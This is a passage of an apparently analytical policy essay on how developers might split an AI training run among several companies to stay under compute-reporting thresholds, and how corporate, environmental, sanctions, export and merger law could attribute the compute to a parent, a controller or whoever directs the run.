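The weak point is the contract. If A and B have only an unwritten understanding, B can claim it found the weights online like anyone else. A regulator would then have to prove the understanding from payments, messages or witnesses, instead of measuring how much compute went into the model.

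Casper and colleagues would require an itemised report that an auditor can check, with an explanation for each estimate and exemption. They also want a separate cost threshold, so that a model would be covered if it exceeded either that or the compute threshold. A developer that buys a service from another company may not know how much compute the seller used, but it knows what it paid. If B bought A's unfinished weights, the price would be in B's accounts. New York's original Act also had a cost threshold, but it made the law narrower because a model had to exceed both thresholds to be covered.

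The principles are less specific about where one project ends and another begins. A large laboratory's basic research may contribute to a dozen models, and Casper and colleagues accept that some of these cases will stay ambiguous. Counting more activities makes it harder to hide part of the work, but it also gives honest developers more to dispute. The Commission counts fewer activities, leaving out teacher models and failed experiments, which makes its total easier to calculate but also easier to game.

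### When no participant knows the total

All of this assumes that somebody can add up the compute each company used. Companies that work on a run at the same time usually can, because they have to agree in advance on the size of the model and the number of steps. Companies that take turns may know less. When C receives a file of weights from B, it can count the parameters but can't tell from the file how many tokens A and B used.

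In a similar case, where an outsider modifies a model and can neither find out nor estimate its training compute, the Commission replaces the one-third criterion with a fixed threshold. For a model with systemic risk, that threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. C would exceed it by a factor of fifteen.

The rule also gives companies a reason to find out the total. In the line of sixteen strangers, the fourth company is not a provider if it knows that its 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP is exactly a third of the compute used before it. If it doesn't know, it has to compare its share with 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which it exceeds, so it becomes a provider. This seems right, because otherwise a company could avoid its duties by not asking where the weights came from.

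SB 53 has no equivalent. A company that fine-tunes weights of unknown origin might have a frontier model without knowing it. This hardly matters now, because the company has no duties unless it uses 10^26 FLOP itself, but it would matter a lot if the legislature removed that condition and counted compute only by the model.

Each participant could report its own share, with an identifier for the model, and the regulator could add the shares up. A, B and C would have to give the same identifier or lie. The reports would need a much lower threshold, perhaps the 10^24 that Seferis and Fist suggest for their detection scheme. Many more companies would have to file reports, but each report could be short and would contain only what the company knows.

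### How EU environmental law adds up divided projects

European courts have dealt with a similar problem in environmental law. Since the 1980s, EU law has required an environmental assessment before authorities approve large construction projects, and many of the rules depend on size. A developer could therefore try to divide a long road or a large quarry into pieces each too small to need one.

The Court of Justice rejected this in 1999, in a case that the Commission brought against Ireland. Ireland required an assessment only for peat extraction covering 50 hectares or more, and no peat project had ever had one, although small-scale extraction had become mechanised and much more intensive. The Court held that splitting projects could not be used to avoid the law, and that Ireland had to consider the projects' cumulative effect.

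A decision from 2009 is closer to the case of A, B and C. A company planned a high-voltage power line between Austria and Italy. Lines of more than 15 kilometres needed an assessment, but only about 7 kilometres of this one were in Austria. The Court held that Austria had to assess its section anyway, because the whole line was over the limit. The line was split because it crossed a border, and nobody had divided it to avoid the rule.

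A court that treated training the same way would count all 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP used to train the model, regardless of how the companies divided it. The power line is a good comparison because a line has a single length, as a model has a single training total. The Irish bogs are a weaker one. Ten small peat works damage a region even if their owners are unconnected, so an authority can add them together without asking whether they are one project. Three unrelated models trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP each do not combine into a more capable one, so a regulator of compute has to establish that the runs produced the same model before adding them together.

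Environmental authorities also have a practical advantage. Anyone who wants to build a power line must apply for permission, and the authority can refuse to proceed until it has seen the plan for the whole line. A, B and C do not need permission to train a model, and none of them has to disclose the plan.

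## Letting formal title decide

A regulator that cannot see the companies' plan could accept their paperwork and credit each company with the computing done on machines it owns or rents in its own name. A, B and C would each have 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and none would have to report in California or New York. Courts in Britain and the United States treat separate companies as separate for most purposes, and some of their reasons apply to compute too, even though crediting compute this way seems to invite evasion of the law.

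### Why a company counts as a separate person

A company can own property, owe money and sue in its own name. Lawyers call this separate legal personality. The leading English case is the House of Lords' *Salomon v. Salomon & Co Ltd*, decided in November 1896 and reported in 1897.

Aron Salomon made boots in Whitechapel, in east London. In 1892 he sold his solvent business to a new company. The law required seven members, so his wife, his daughter and four of his sons took one share each, and he held the other 20,001. The company paid him partly in debentures, secured debts that a company must repay before its ordinary ones. It failed the following year after strikes in the boot trade. Repaying an outside lender would leave about £1,055, which Salomon claimed under his debentures. His claim would leave nothing for the ordinary creditors, who were owed £7,733.

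The lower courts ordered Salomon to cover those debts himself. The trial judge thought the company was only an alias for him, and the Court of Appeal called the arrangement "a mere scheme" to trade with limited liability. The House of Lords unanimously reversed them. Lord Macnaghten held that a company is "a different person altogether" from the people who sign its founding document, even if the same man manages the business and takes the profits. Lord Halsbury considered the signers' motives irrelevant. Lord Herschell assumed that the six relatives held their shares as nominees for Salomon and concluded that this made no difference.

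On this reasoning, a founder who owned every share in A, B and C would still be a different person from each of them. A would own its chips and the operations they performed.

However, the judges were interpreting the Companies Act 1862, not deciding what Parliament ought to allow. Herschell thought Parliament might have required each member to have a substantial interest if it had foreseen such companies. He also reasoned that creditors had a choice, because "no one need trust a limited liability company unless he so please", and anyone considering it could look up who held the shares. People whom a dangerous model might harm have not chosen to deal with A, and reading its share register would not protect them.

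### When a parent company answers for its subsidiary

The neighbours of a polluting factory do not choose its owner either. In 1965 CPC International, later renamed Bestfoods, set up a subsidiary, whose shares it owned, to buy a chemical plant near Muskegon, Michigan. CPC sold the subsidiary in 1972. Some years later, state officials found thousands of leaking drums of waste at the site, and the federal government sued CPC, among others, for clean-up costs. A 1980 federal law requires anyone who "owned or operated" such a site at the time of the dumping to pay.

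In *U.S. v. Bestfoods* (1998), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously treated a parent company and its subsidiary as legally separate. A parent is not liable for a subsidiary's acts just because it owns the shares and picks the directors. A court can disregard the separation, or "pierce the corporate veil", mainly when somebody has misused the company for a wrongful purpose such as fraud. Congress can change this rule, but must do so directly.

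However, a parent that operates the plant itself is liable for its own acts, without any need to pierce the veil. In the full opinion, published by FindLaw, the Court distinguished this from the ordinary oversight a parent is allowed, such as monitoring the subsidiary's performance, supervising its budget and setting general policies. Courts also presume that someone who is a director of both companies acts for the subsidiary when running it. But one CPC manager, G.R.D. Williams, held no post at the subsidiary and still gave instructions on how it should answer environmental regulators. The Court sent the case back for the lower courts to decide whether CPC had operated the plant through him. A federal appeals court relied on the same test in a 2020 case about chromium production during the Second World War, according to Alston & Bird's *Environmental & Land Use Briefing* (2020).

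California and New York also attach their duties to an activity, namely training a model. Suppose one parent company owns A, B and C. If it only appoints their directors and approves their budgets, the three companies are still the ones using the compute. But if the parent's own chief engineer chooses the size of the model and tells A when to hand the weights to B, the parent is arguably training the model itself and using all 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

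The parent could give the engineer a post in each company, and courts would then presume he was acting for whichever one he was running at the time. But the Court noted that this presumption weakens when someone acts plainly against the subsidiary's interests and to the parent's advantage. A giving B an expensive unfinished model for nothing would be a good example. So formal title is not always decisive in American law, even without a rule written for split training runs.

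### The argument for stopping there

One argument for a pure formal-title rule is that owners need to know in advance whether a duty applies to them. Another is that a company register is easy to check, whereas inquiries into who is behind a company intrude on private business and let officials choose whom to investigate. A third is that independent firms remain separate when they cooperate on a project, and the law should treat them as separate. If these arguments are right, a regulator should compare only each company's own compute with the threshold.

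### Knowing in advance

Halsbury argued in *Salomon* that if Parliament had meant to prohibit something, "you ought to know what that something is". He asked whether all seven shareholders had to be independent, and how much influence one could have over the rest, and found no answer in the Act. A vague rule against "connected" AI developers would create the same uncertainty. If formal title decides, A can work out its position from its own invoices. If the law added the three shares together, A could finish its third in March with nothing to report, then acquire a duty in September because C had continued the work.

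This is a good reason to write clear rules, but a clear rule can cover more than formal title. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Dole Food Co. v. Patrickson* (2003), Latin American farm workers had sued over exposure to a pesticide. Two Israeli chemical companies wanted to move the case to a federal court, which they could do if a foreign state owned most of their shares. Israel had owned them only through a chain of other companies. The Court held, by seven votes to two, that Israel had to own the shares itself and that controlling the companies was not enough. The majority observed that Congress says so when it wants to include indirect ownership. One statute, for example, defines a newspaper owner as anyone who owns or controls newspapers directly or through subsidiaries.

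Justice Breyer dissented. The law's purpose was to protect foreign states in American courts, and he saw no reason why that protection should depend on how many layers of companies a state used.

The disagreement matters for SB 53, which mentions affiliates for revenue but not for compute. The legislature could add a sentence saying whether affiliates' compute should be combined. Otherwise, a court that reasoned like the majority would probably treat the omission as deliberate and count the shares of A, B and C separately, while one that reasoned like Breyer would consider the Act's purpose and might add them up.

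Certainty also helps anyone planning a split, because the number that reassures A tells the founder how many companies to form. In Britain, Companies House has charged £100 to register a company online since February 2026, £50 for the yearly confirmation of its details and £13 to dissolve it. A developer that already had one company could add two, keep them for a year and close them for

2 × (100 + 50 + 13) = £326.

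By comparison, Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost $490 million, about a million times the fees. Lawyers and accountants would charge far more than the registry, but still very little compared with the cost of the training run. At Grok 4's cost per operation, the run that A, B and C share would cost about $147 million, or $49 million each. Developers also have larger expenses than the final run. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and that only about a tenth of this went to the final training of released models.

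A split on paper need not make training technically harder either, since A, B and C could rent the same cluster in successive months. A founder today can also own all three companies alone, whereas Salomon needed six relatives to form one.

### What a register can show

According to Business Wales' *Companies House fees are changing from 1 February 2026*, Companies House registers company information and makes it available to the public. An official could therefore confirm within minutes that A, B and C exist.

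Relying on a register takes little effort partly because the register leaves things out. The 1862 Act barred companies from recording trusts in their share registers, so Salomon's relatives would have looked like any other shareholders whether or not they held their shares for him. Records are useful only to people who read them. In *Salomon*, Lord Watson saw no reason to doubt that creditors never looked at the register of debentures, although he thought they should have.

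A bigger gap is that a company register doesn't show who owns a set of chips or who rents them, and these may be different companies. Epoch AI's data on AI supercomputers has separate columns for owners and users. A formal-title rule has to assign the operations to one or the other. If they belonged to the owner of the chips, a cloud provider with thirty unrelated customers, each training a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, would have 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP and a duty to report, although nobody had trained a large model. Going by the rental contract makes more sense, but those contracts are private, so an official has to ask for them.

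### Privacy and selective enforcement

*Dole Food* gives the privacy argument some support. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected a test of control that would require courts to inquire "in every case" into a state's past dealings with a company, though its main reason was the wording of the statute. AI developers have ordinary commercial reasons to keep their dealings private, since a contract between A and B might reveal the model's size or the price of the data.

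The worry about selective enforcement is reasonable too. An official who could investigate any firms that did business together might start with the ones he disliked. Newdegate made a similar complaint about the Anti-Corn Law League's supporters, whom he accused of objecting to genuine voters.

But a formal-title rule also requires some intrusion. To check that A used only 5 × 10^25 FLOP, an inspector has to see its hardware records and rental contracts. Asking whether A received weights from another company or passed any on would not be much more intrusive. If every company above a certain size had to answer that question on the same form, officials would have less freedom to pick their targets. A company could lie on the form. But finding a hidden founder would take a much more intrusive investigation, so the privacy argument is stronger against searching for hidden owners than against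 asking about weight transfers.

Letting formal title decide can also be unfair. A developer that trains a model within one company has to report, while a competitor that splits the training of an identical model among three companies does not. The reporting burden then falls on developers that have not hired lawyers to help them avoid it.

### Firms that only cooperate

Three universities might pool their computing budgets to train a model that none of them could afford alone. Each has its own staff and governing body, and each could withdraw halfway through. In a sham, by contrast, A, B and C have no staff, the founder provides all the money, and the directors sign whatever he sends them. An ordinary cloud customer may rent chips in the same building as other developers, but it neither sends them weights nor receives any from them.

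A formal-title rule exempts all of these cases. That is the right result for the cloud customer, because there is no shared model. But the universities and the founder have each produced a model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP that nobody has to report.

The universities would have a fair complaint if the law treated them as a single developer for every purpose. Three institutions with annual revenues of $200 million each would together exceed SB 53's $500 million threshold and have to publish a framework for catastrophic risks, which none of them would have to do alone. They might also become responsible for one another's mistakes. This would discourage sharing among the institutions that need it most.

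But a law can count the universities' compute together without merging them. They could choose one member to file the report and remain separate for revenue, debts and penalties. The Court did something similar in *Bestfoods*, where CPC could be liable for its own conduct at the plant while its subsidiary remained a separate company. Filing the report would imply only that the universities had trained a large model, not that they had done anything wrong.

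### When formal title would be enough

Formal title works well if the threshold already counts training compute per model rather than per owner. The name on the contract or the release then decides only who files the report, so the developer gains nothing by splitting the compute among more companies. The EU's rule comes close to this.

Letting formal title decide would also be safer if separate companies always had separate owners. Dividing the run would then be risky for the founder, because A's owner could keep $49 million worth of unfinished weights or sell them to a competitor. But the rule cannot guarantee separate owners, since one person may own all three companies.

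Otherwise, the duty has to be minor enough that the public loses little when a developer avoids it. A low cost of compliance isn't enough, because forming two more companies may cost the developer even less. A missing registration might do little harm if the developer announces the model anyway, but a missing report of a serious accident could do much more.

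## Letting beneficial interest or control decide

If a missing report could do real harm, a regulator has to look beyond the names on the contracts. It could look for whoever profits from A, B and C, whoever can direct the three companies, or whoever directs this training run and keeps the weights. These are often the same person. When they are not, whether anyone has to report can depend on which of them the regulator looks for.

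### Profit, control of the company and control of the run

Attributing compute to whoever profits from it resembles the rents rule of 1695, which gave the vote to the person who received the income from the land. Unlike a vote, however, a company's profits are easy to divide. Suppose one parent owns 60 per cent of A, B and C, and the law credits it with 60 per cent of their compute. Its total is

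0.6 × 1.5 × 10^26 = 9 × 10^25 FLOP,

which is below the American threshold, and the other shareholders have less. A parent that owned all three companies could get below the threshold by selling a third of its shares, and would still run the companies as before. The law could instead credit all the compute to anyone who takes more than half the profits, but that wouldn't cover a founder who lets other people keep the money.

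Control of the company means the power to decide what it does, usually by choosing its directors. If the directors of A, B and C always follow a founder's instructions, he controls all three even if he takes no profit. But three independent firms that agree to build a model together each still control themselves, so each has only 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

Control of the run is narrower. Whoever has it chooses the size of the model and the amount of training data, and decides when A passes the weights to B and who may use the finished model. Three equal partners make these decisions jointly, so they share responsibility for all 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

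| Situation | Who profits | Who controls the companies | Who directs the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| One parent owns A, B and C and plans the training | Parent, 1.5 × 10^26 | Parent, 1.5 × 10^26 | Parent, 1.5 × 10^26 |
| A hidden founder gives the orders, but three other owners keep the profits | Each owner, 5 × 10^25 | Founder, 1.5 × 10^26 | Founder, 1.5 × 10^26 |
| Three independent firms build one model under a joint plan | Each firm's owners, 5 × 10^25 | Each firm, 5 × 10^25 | All three jointly, 1.5 × 10^26 |
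| One parent owns three companies that each train a different model | Parent, 1.5 × 10^26 | Parent, 1.5 × 10^26 | Nobody has more than 5 × 10^25 for one model |

In the last row, counting compute by who profits from or controls the companies puts the parent's total above the threshold, even though no single model exceeds it. A law that uses either method needs to limit each total to compute used for the same model.

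Control of the run gives the most sensible answer in all four rows, but it is the hardest to prove. Share registers and company rules show who can appoint directors, but the evidence of who decided how long to train is in schedules, messages and engineers' memories.

### Regulating companies by their spending

Dean Ball warned in 2024 that splitting could make compute thresholds useless. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), he and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating large AI developers as organisations, instead of waiting for one of their models to exceed a threshold. They point to OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model that beat many larger ones at mathematics and coding but probably took far less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Some dangers do not come from a particular model. For example, a developer might guard a powerful algorithm badly, or fail to vet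 an employee who sabotages its safety systems.

Their sample law covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure and the wording are illustrative. A regulator applying such a law would add up several companies' budgets, so it would not have to prove that they had worked on the same model.

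The run that A, B and C share would cost only about $147 million, so one company could do all of it and still not be covered by a billion-dollar rule. A developer that spends $2.4 billion a year is a better test. If it divides its research equally among three companies, each spends $800 million and the rule covers none of them.

Ball and Ramakrishnan answer this objection by arguing that American law already has four ways of dealing with such "corporate engineering", and they cite examples of each.

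Veil piercing, which the U.S. Supreme Court discussed in *Bestfoods*, can make shareholders liable for the obligations of a company they have misused. *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966) concerned a New York taxi fleet divided among ten companies, each with two taxis and the minimum insurance. A man injured by one of the taxis sued the fleet's owner personally. New York's highest court rejected that claim as he had worded it, but accepted that the ten companies might be liable together if they were really one business.

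Under substantive consolidation, a bankruptcy court pools the assets and debts of related companies and pays their creditors from the common fund. The appeals court refused to do this in *In re Owens Corning* (2005), the case that Ball and Ramakrishnan cite.

In labour law, the integrated enterprise test treats nominally separate firms as one employer if they have linked operations, common management, central control of labour relations and common ownership. The U.S. Supreme Court relied on it in 1965 in a dispute at an Alabama radio station, which belonged to a group whose combined receipts were large enough for the National Labor Relations Board to take the case.

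Under banking law, the Federal Reserve supervises a company as the owner of a bank if the company controls it. A company controls a bank if it holds at least 25 per cent of any class of voting shares or can elect most of the directors. The Federal Reserve can also find that a company with fewer shares has a controlling influence.

The first two doctrines suit a reporting duty poorly. Courts use them to settle debts after something has gone wrong, and both examples show how reluctant courts are to do so. The labour and banking tests are more useful because they determine in advance whether a rule applies. The 1965 case was about whether related firms could be counted together to reach a threshold. But a legislature would have to write a similar test into an AI law. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause mentions only "an individual or entity", although elsewhere they say that regulation should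 cover related entities acting in concert.

They also argue that evasion would be obvious because so few companies are at the frontier. This is persuasive for a rule that applies at $1 billion of spending a year, since a group of new companies spending on that scale would be easy to notice. It is less persuasive for a fixed compute threshold, as is Heim and Pilz's similar argument.

### Why California's revenue test does not help

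SB 53 already has a rule for related companies, but applies it to only one of its two thresholds, the one for revenue. It defines an affiliate as a person "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" another, directly or through intermediaries. A frontier developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

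However, a company's revenue matters only if it is a frontier developer, and the compute part of that definition does not count affiliates' compute. If A, B and C each use 5 × 10^25 FLOP, none of them has to publish a framework for catastrophic risks, even if their parent earns $100 billion a year. Adding up the group's revenue increases the duties of companies the Act already covers, but does not extend the Act to other companies.

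The legislature could close much of this gap by inserting "together with its affiliates" into the compute condition as well. That condition concerns the computing power used to train a particular frontier model, so the change would not combine the compute for a group's unrelated models. It would also leave out the graduate student who fine-tunes published weights, because she is not an affiliate of the company that released them.

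The change would cover subsidiaries of one parent. It would also cover the hidden founder's companies if somebody could prove that he controlled them, though the Act does not define control. It would not cover three independent firms with a joint plan, since no firm controls another and no one controls all three.

### Ownership percentages in sanctions and export law

An ownership threshold makes control easier to recognise. Under the US Treasury's 50 percent rule, a company is automatically subject to sanctions if sanctioned people or companies own half of it or more. Since 2014 the Treasury has added their shares together, so two sanctioned owners with 25 percent each are enough.

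The rule also applies through chains of companies. If a sanctioned man owns half of company X, and X owns half of company Y, he is entitled to only a quarter of Y's profits, but the Treasury still treats Y as sanctioned. Applied to compute, this method would attribute all 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP to a parent that owns 60 per cent of A, B and C, whereas a proportional rule would attribute only 9 × 10^25 FLOP.

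A bank can apply the rule from an ownership chart without asking who gives the orders, but this also makes the rule possible to avoid. A founder could keep 49 per cent of each company and give the rest to friends who vote as he wishes. The Treasury has looked beyond the percentage when negotiating with a particular owner. Before lifting sanctions on the energy group En+ in 2019, it required the Russian businessman Oleg Deripaska to reduce his stake from about 70 per cent to about 45, and to accept limits on his voting rights and a board with a majority of independent directors.

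The Commerce Department copied the 50 per cent figure for its own lists of restricted foreign companies in September 2025. Previously, a listed company's subsidiary could usually buy American technology unless it was itself listed. The new Affiliates Rule extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed entities. It was in force for about six weeks before the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended it for a year. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged it until 10 January 2027.

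*US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (DIGITIMES, 2026) reports that the delay is part of a trade truce with China. The delay is therefore weak evidence about whether the rule worked, but it shows that a government may give up an ownership rule for reasons unrelated to evasion.

A newer export rule applies a similar idea to rented compute. Since 2009, BIS had held that providing computing power over the internet did not count as exporting the chips, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Companies in China could therefore rent chips abroad that they were not allowed to import. Since 19 November 2026, suppliers have needed a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will provide large amounts of compute to companies from China or certain other countries.

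According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule covers any customer whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of the countries, wherever the customer is registered. If A, B and C were Singaporean companies with a parent in Shanghai, the data centre would have to count all three as Chinese.

The rule also adds up machines in "linked data centers", so an operator cannot avoid it by spreading them across several connected buildings. The threshold is a combined speed equivalent to roughly 760 of NVIDIA's H100 chips, while A alone needs about 11,700 to finish its third of the training in 100 days. Of existing American rules, this one comes closest to tracing compute to whoever controls the customer. But it uses the parent to determine which country the compute is going to, and it does not add up the operations used to train a single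 model.

### Power over the decisions that matter

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has had to decide when two separately owned businesses count as one for a numerical threshold. Factories that emit more than a set amount of pollution need a stricter permit. Regulators combine the emissions of neighbouring plants if the plants belong to the same industrial group and are under "common control", a term that neither Congress nor the EPA had defined.

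The EPA used to interpret "common control" broadly. It looked for shared staff, managers or equipment, and sometimes found common control only because two businesses depended on each other and could influence each other's output. It changed its interpretation when it considered the Keystone landfill in Pennsylvania. Meadowbrook Energy, a neighbouring business, planned to buy the landfill's gas, pipe it over and turn it into fuel. Neither company owned any part of the other, but Keystone would normally dispose of its gas through Meadowbrook, and Meadowbrook would rely on Keystone for its first supplies.

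In a letter to Pennsylvania, EPA (2018) narrowed control to the power to dictate decisions that could affect whether the pollution rules apply or whether a plant complies with them. Dependence alone was no longer enough to establish control, so the state could treat the landfill and the gas plant as separate. The EPA repeated this reading later that year in a letter about a Wisconsin case involving the energy company Ameresco.

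One reason was that the EPA did not want to hold companies responsible for decisions they had no power over, as the National Law Review explained. Meadowbrook had pointed out that if the state combined the two plants, a Keystone manager would have to certify that Meadowbrook was complying with the law. He could face criminal charges if he was wrong, even though he had no access to Meadowbrook's equipment.

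The same distinction works for a shared training run. B depends on A for its unfinished weights, much as Meadowbrook depended on Keystone for gas, but that doesn't mean A controls B. But if A can decide how many tokens B trains on, A can decide whether the model exceeds 10^26 FLOP. That is the kind of decision the EPA had in mind, because it determines whether the law applies.

The EPA's wording fits three equal partners less well, because none of them can dictate to the others. In an older memorandum, from 1996, the EPA described control as including the power "to make or veto" important decisions. That would cover partners who must all approve the model's size. A compute law would need to cover joint decisions explicitly, or a developer could avoid it by giving each of three companies a veto.

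### Microsoft and OpenAI

Many AI developers have a large investor that also supplies their chips. The best-documented example is Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) investigated whether this partnership amounted to a merger. British merger law distinguishes between material influence over another company's policy, de facto control of that policy, and full legal control.

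The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) found that Microsoft had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but did not have de facto control. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion, had an exclusive licence to most of OpenAI's intellectual property, and until January 2025 had been OpenAI's only supplier of compute. But it could not appoint a director, and OpenAI decided which models to develop and what research to pursue. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 without telling Microsoft in advance. He returned four days later, and the CMA opened its investigation partly because Microsoft might have played an important role in his return.

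On these facts, OpenAI controlled its own training runs and would have had to report them. Microsoft supplied the machines and stood to profit from the result, but it did not decide what to train. The answer would change if Microsoft had the right to choose the size of a model or to withhold compute until OpenAI changed its plans.

Vaithyanathan (2026), in *Why Merger Law Misses Frontier AI's Ownership Structure*, reports that a restructuring in October 2025 has since left Microsoft with about 27 per cent of OpenAI and without its right of first refusal to supply compute. If the law divided compute by shareholding, Microsoft would have about 4 × 10^25 FLOP of a 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP run. Other investors would have the rest, and quite possibly none would have enough to report. Under a 50 per cent rule, Microsoft would have none.

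Deciding who controls a company can also take a long time. The CMA needed nearly fifteen months, partly because the partnership kept changing, and said there was no "bright line" between material influence and de facto control. Such an investigation is too slow for a duty that begins during a 100-day training run. A test based on the run would probably be quicker, at least if the companies answered honestly, because OpenAI could have said on the first day who had chosen the model's size and who would receive the weights.

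### Runs with thousands of volunteers

An open decentralised run may have no company in control. If 20,000 volunteers on a network the size of Folding@home together performed 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the run would reach twice the European threshold, but the average volunteer would contribute 10^21 FLOP. It would be pointless to ask each volunteer for a report on a model they did not design.

Looking for whoever profits doesn't help much either. If the organisers publish the weights, anyone can use the model. Some networks also pay contributors in cryptocurrency, so the people who profit might simply be those who rented out the most chips.

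However, somebody usually directs the run. The organisers of Covenant-72B chose the model's design, set how often participants exchanged updates and released the finished weights. They could have reported the whole run even without owning most of the chips. The same would be true of a founder who paid 1,000 people to pose as volunteers while he made the decisions.

It is harder to say who directed Teutonic-I, since its contributors competed to replace one another's versions. No single contributor planned the final weights. The people who wrote the competition's rules set the model's size and decided how to judge each version, so they are the most plausible candidates. If they had published the software and left the participants to run it, there might be nobody who directed the model.

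Who holds the weights may not show who is in control either. In pipeline training, nobody needs to hold the whole model during training, and once the organisers have published it, anyone can have a copy. A legal test should therefore count an exclusive right to the finished weights as evidence of control, but not require it.

For now, a law could exclude truly leaderless runs with little loss. Covenant-72B, the largest known decentralised run, was far below both thresholds, and it had organisers. The exclusion would matter more if a network without organisers reached 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP.

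### Control through a contract

A founder could also direct a training run without owning shares in the companies involved or choosing their directors. Suppose he hires company A to train a model of a given size on his data, company B to continue training from A's weights, and company C to finish training and deliver the model only to him. He pays each company a fixed fee, and each remains free to work for other customers.

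A 50 per cent rule would miss him, because he owns no part of the companies. He might not control them in any ordinary sense either. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's definition of control, which the EPA once followed, includes power exercised through a "contract, or otherwise", but the power must be over a company's management and policies. An order for one job may not give him that power. He does control the run, since he chose the model and will keep the weights.

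According to Faegre Drinker (2025), the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued guidance in January 2025 telling American cloud providers to look for warning signs when they trained an advanced model for a foreign company's US subsidiary and then transferred the weights to it. BIS has since rescinded most of the regulation that the guidance came with. In other guidance that month, BIS recognised that different parties may own a data centre, own the chips inside it and have access to the compute. Several contracts may separate the building's owner from the developer, so a regulator that knows only who owns the building may not know who is training the model.

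Many contracts give someone power over a training run without making that person its developer. A bank can withdraw a loan, and a cloud provider can cut off a customer who does not pay. If these powers counted as control, a provider with a hundred customers might have to report a hundred models. The law could avoid this by listing the decisions that matter, such as how large the model is, how much it is trained and who receives the weights. Anyone with the right to make one of these decisions, alone or jointly, would be a developer. A right to stop the work only for non-payment would not make someone a developer.

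### Overreach

The main objection to looking behind formal title is that such a rule could cover too many people. Vaithyanathan, who wants competition authorities to examine AI partnerships earlier, accepts that any standard broad enough to identify dispersed influence would also cover ordinary investment. An investor with 10 per cent of three developers might have duties for all of their models. Investors might then avoid small developers, which would benefit large ones with plenty of cash.

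This objection is strong against counting every form of influence but much weaker against counting control of the run. A passive investor does not choose the training data, and a company's unrelated models would remain separate. The person in control could also file one report for everyone, so no partner would have to certify work it couldn't inspect, which the Keystone manager might have had to do.

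Uncertainty is harder to remove, because a developer may not know in advance whether an official will decide that a friendly investor had a say over the model. Banking law offers a possible compromise. It sets a fixed percentage but also lets regulators examine doubtful cases below it. A compute law could presume that anyone with half the votes in several companies directs the training run those companies share, and let that person prove otherwise. Below half, the regulator would have to prove that the person directs the run. Most companies could then tell from their share registers how the law would treat them, though a few difficult cases would remain.

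### Hidden owners and cloud customers

The other objection is that a determined founder will hide what they own or control. Companies already use subsidiaries to legally get around restrictions on AI. The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026) cites reports that OpenAI and Google supplied AI services to Singaporean subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, three companies on a Pentagon list of firms with suspected links to the Chinese military. The parents of those subsidiaries were publicly known, but the think tank's research on spyware firms found that cross-border investment often made it difficult to trace the firms' ultimate owners.

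Cloud providers are well placed to ask who owns or controls their customers. In a comment to the Commerce Department, *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, Lennart Heim and Janet Egan (2023) proposed that providers identify the beneficial owners and key staff of very large customers, so that a developer could not hide behind a shell company. Providers already know how many chip-hours each customer uses because they bill for them.

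They suggested warnings when a customer reached 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold, which was then 10^26 FLOP under the executive order. A, B and C would each reach exactly 50 per cent, triggering the first warning. But the provider would have to complete its identity checks only when a customer reached the full threshold, and none of the three would. If the founder used four companies, each would perform 3.75 × 10^25 FLOP, too little to trigger a warning.

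Heim and Egan also wanted providers to share information about customers close to the threshold. They suggested private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the names that appear on both their lists without revealing the others. This would expose a single customer that had divided its work among several providers. It would not connect A, B and C by company name alone, so the providers would need to compare beneficial owners as well.

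The checks would therefore have to start much lower. Seferis and Fist's figure of 10^24 FLOP would be a reasonable starting point, since a run that size would cost about $1 million at Grok 4's cost per operation. It is not excessive to ask who owns a customer that spends that much. Banks in the United States and Canada spent an estimated $56.7 billion on compliance with financial-crime rules in 2022, but Heim and Egan note that those rules affect every customer. Far fewer people rent enough compute to train a large model, although a limit of 10^24 would cover many more of them than the 10^26 that Heim and Egan had in mind.

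Heim and Egan expected most of the ownership information to be available already, because a federal register of beneficial owners was due to open in January 2024. The Treasury exempted American companies from it in March 2025, so a cloud provider would now have to collect the information from its American corporate customers itself. A dishonest founder could name a nominee as the owner.

Recent export rules should make such checks more common. A January rule (Federal Register, 2026) makes some licences for chip exports to China conditional on the recipient screening its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. Data centres that rent compute to foreign companies also have reason to find out where their customers' ultimate parents are, since November's rule depends on it. Providers could use the same information to detect that A, B and C had the same parent, if a law required it.

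Names of key staff may be more useful than names of owners when the founder is hiding. The Atlantic Council observes that people from spyware companies regularly reappear at new ones, and recommends tracking these people as well as the companies. A founder can fairly easily put a stranger's name on a share register, but he would find it much harder to train one model at three companies without the same engineers working at more than one of them, or at least talking to one another. A provider could check for control of the run directly by asking each customer who is technically in charge and whether the job will start from another company's weights.

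To reach developers that train on their own chips, a regulator would have to ask chip buyers the same questions, perhaps through the registry that Rahman recommends. If the founder, directors and engineers all lied, the regulator would still need a whistleblower or a bank record to prove who was in charge.

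## Prohibiting splits made in order to avoid the threshold

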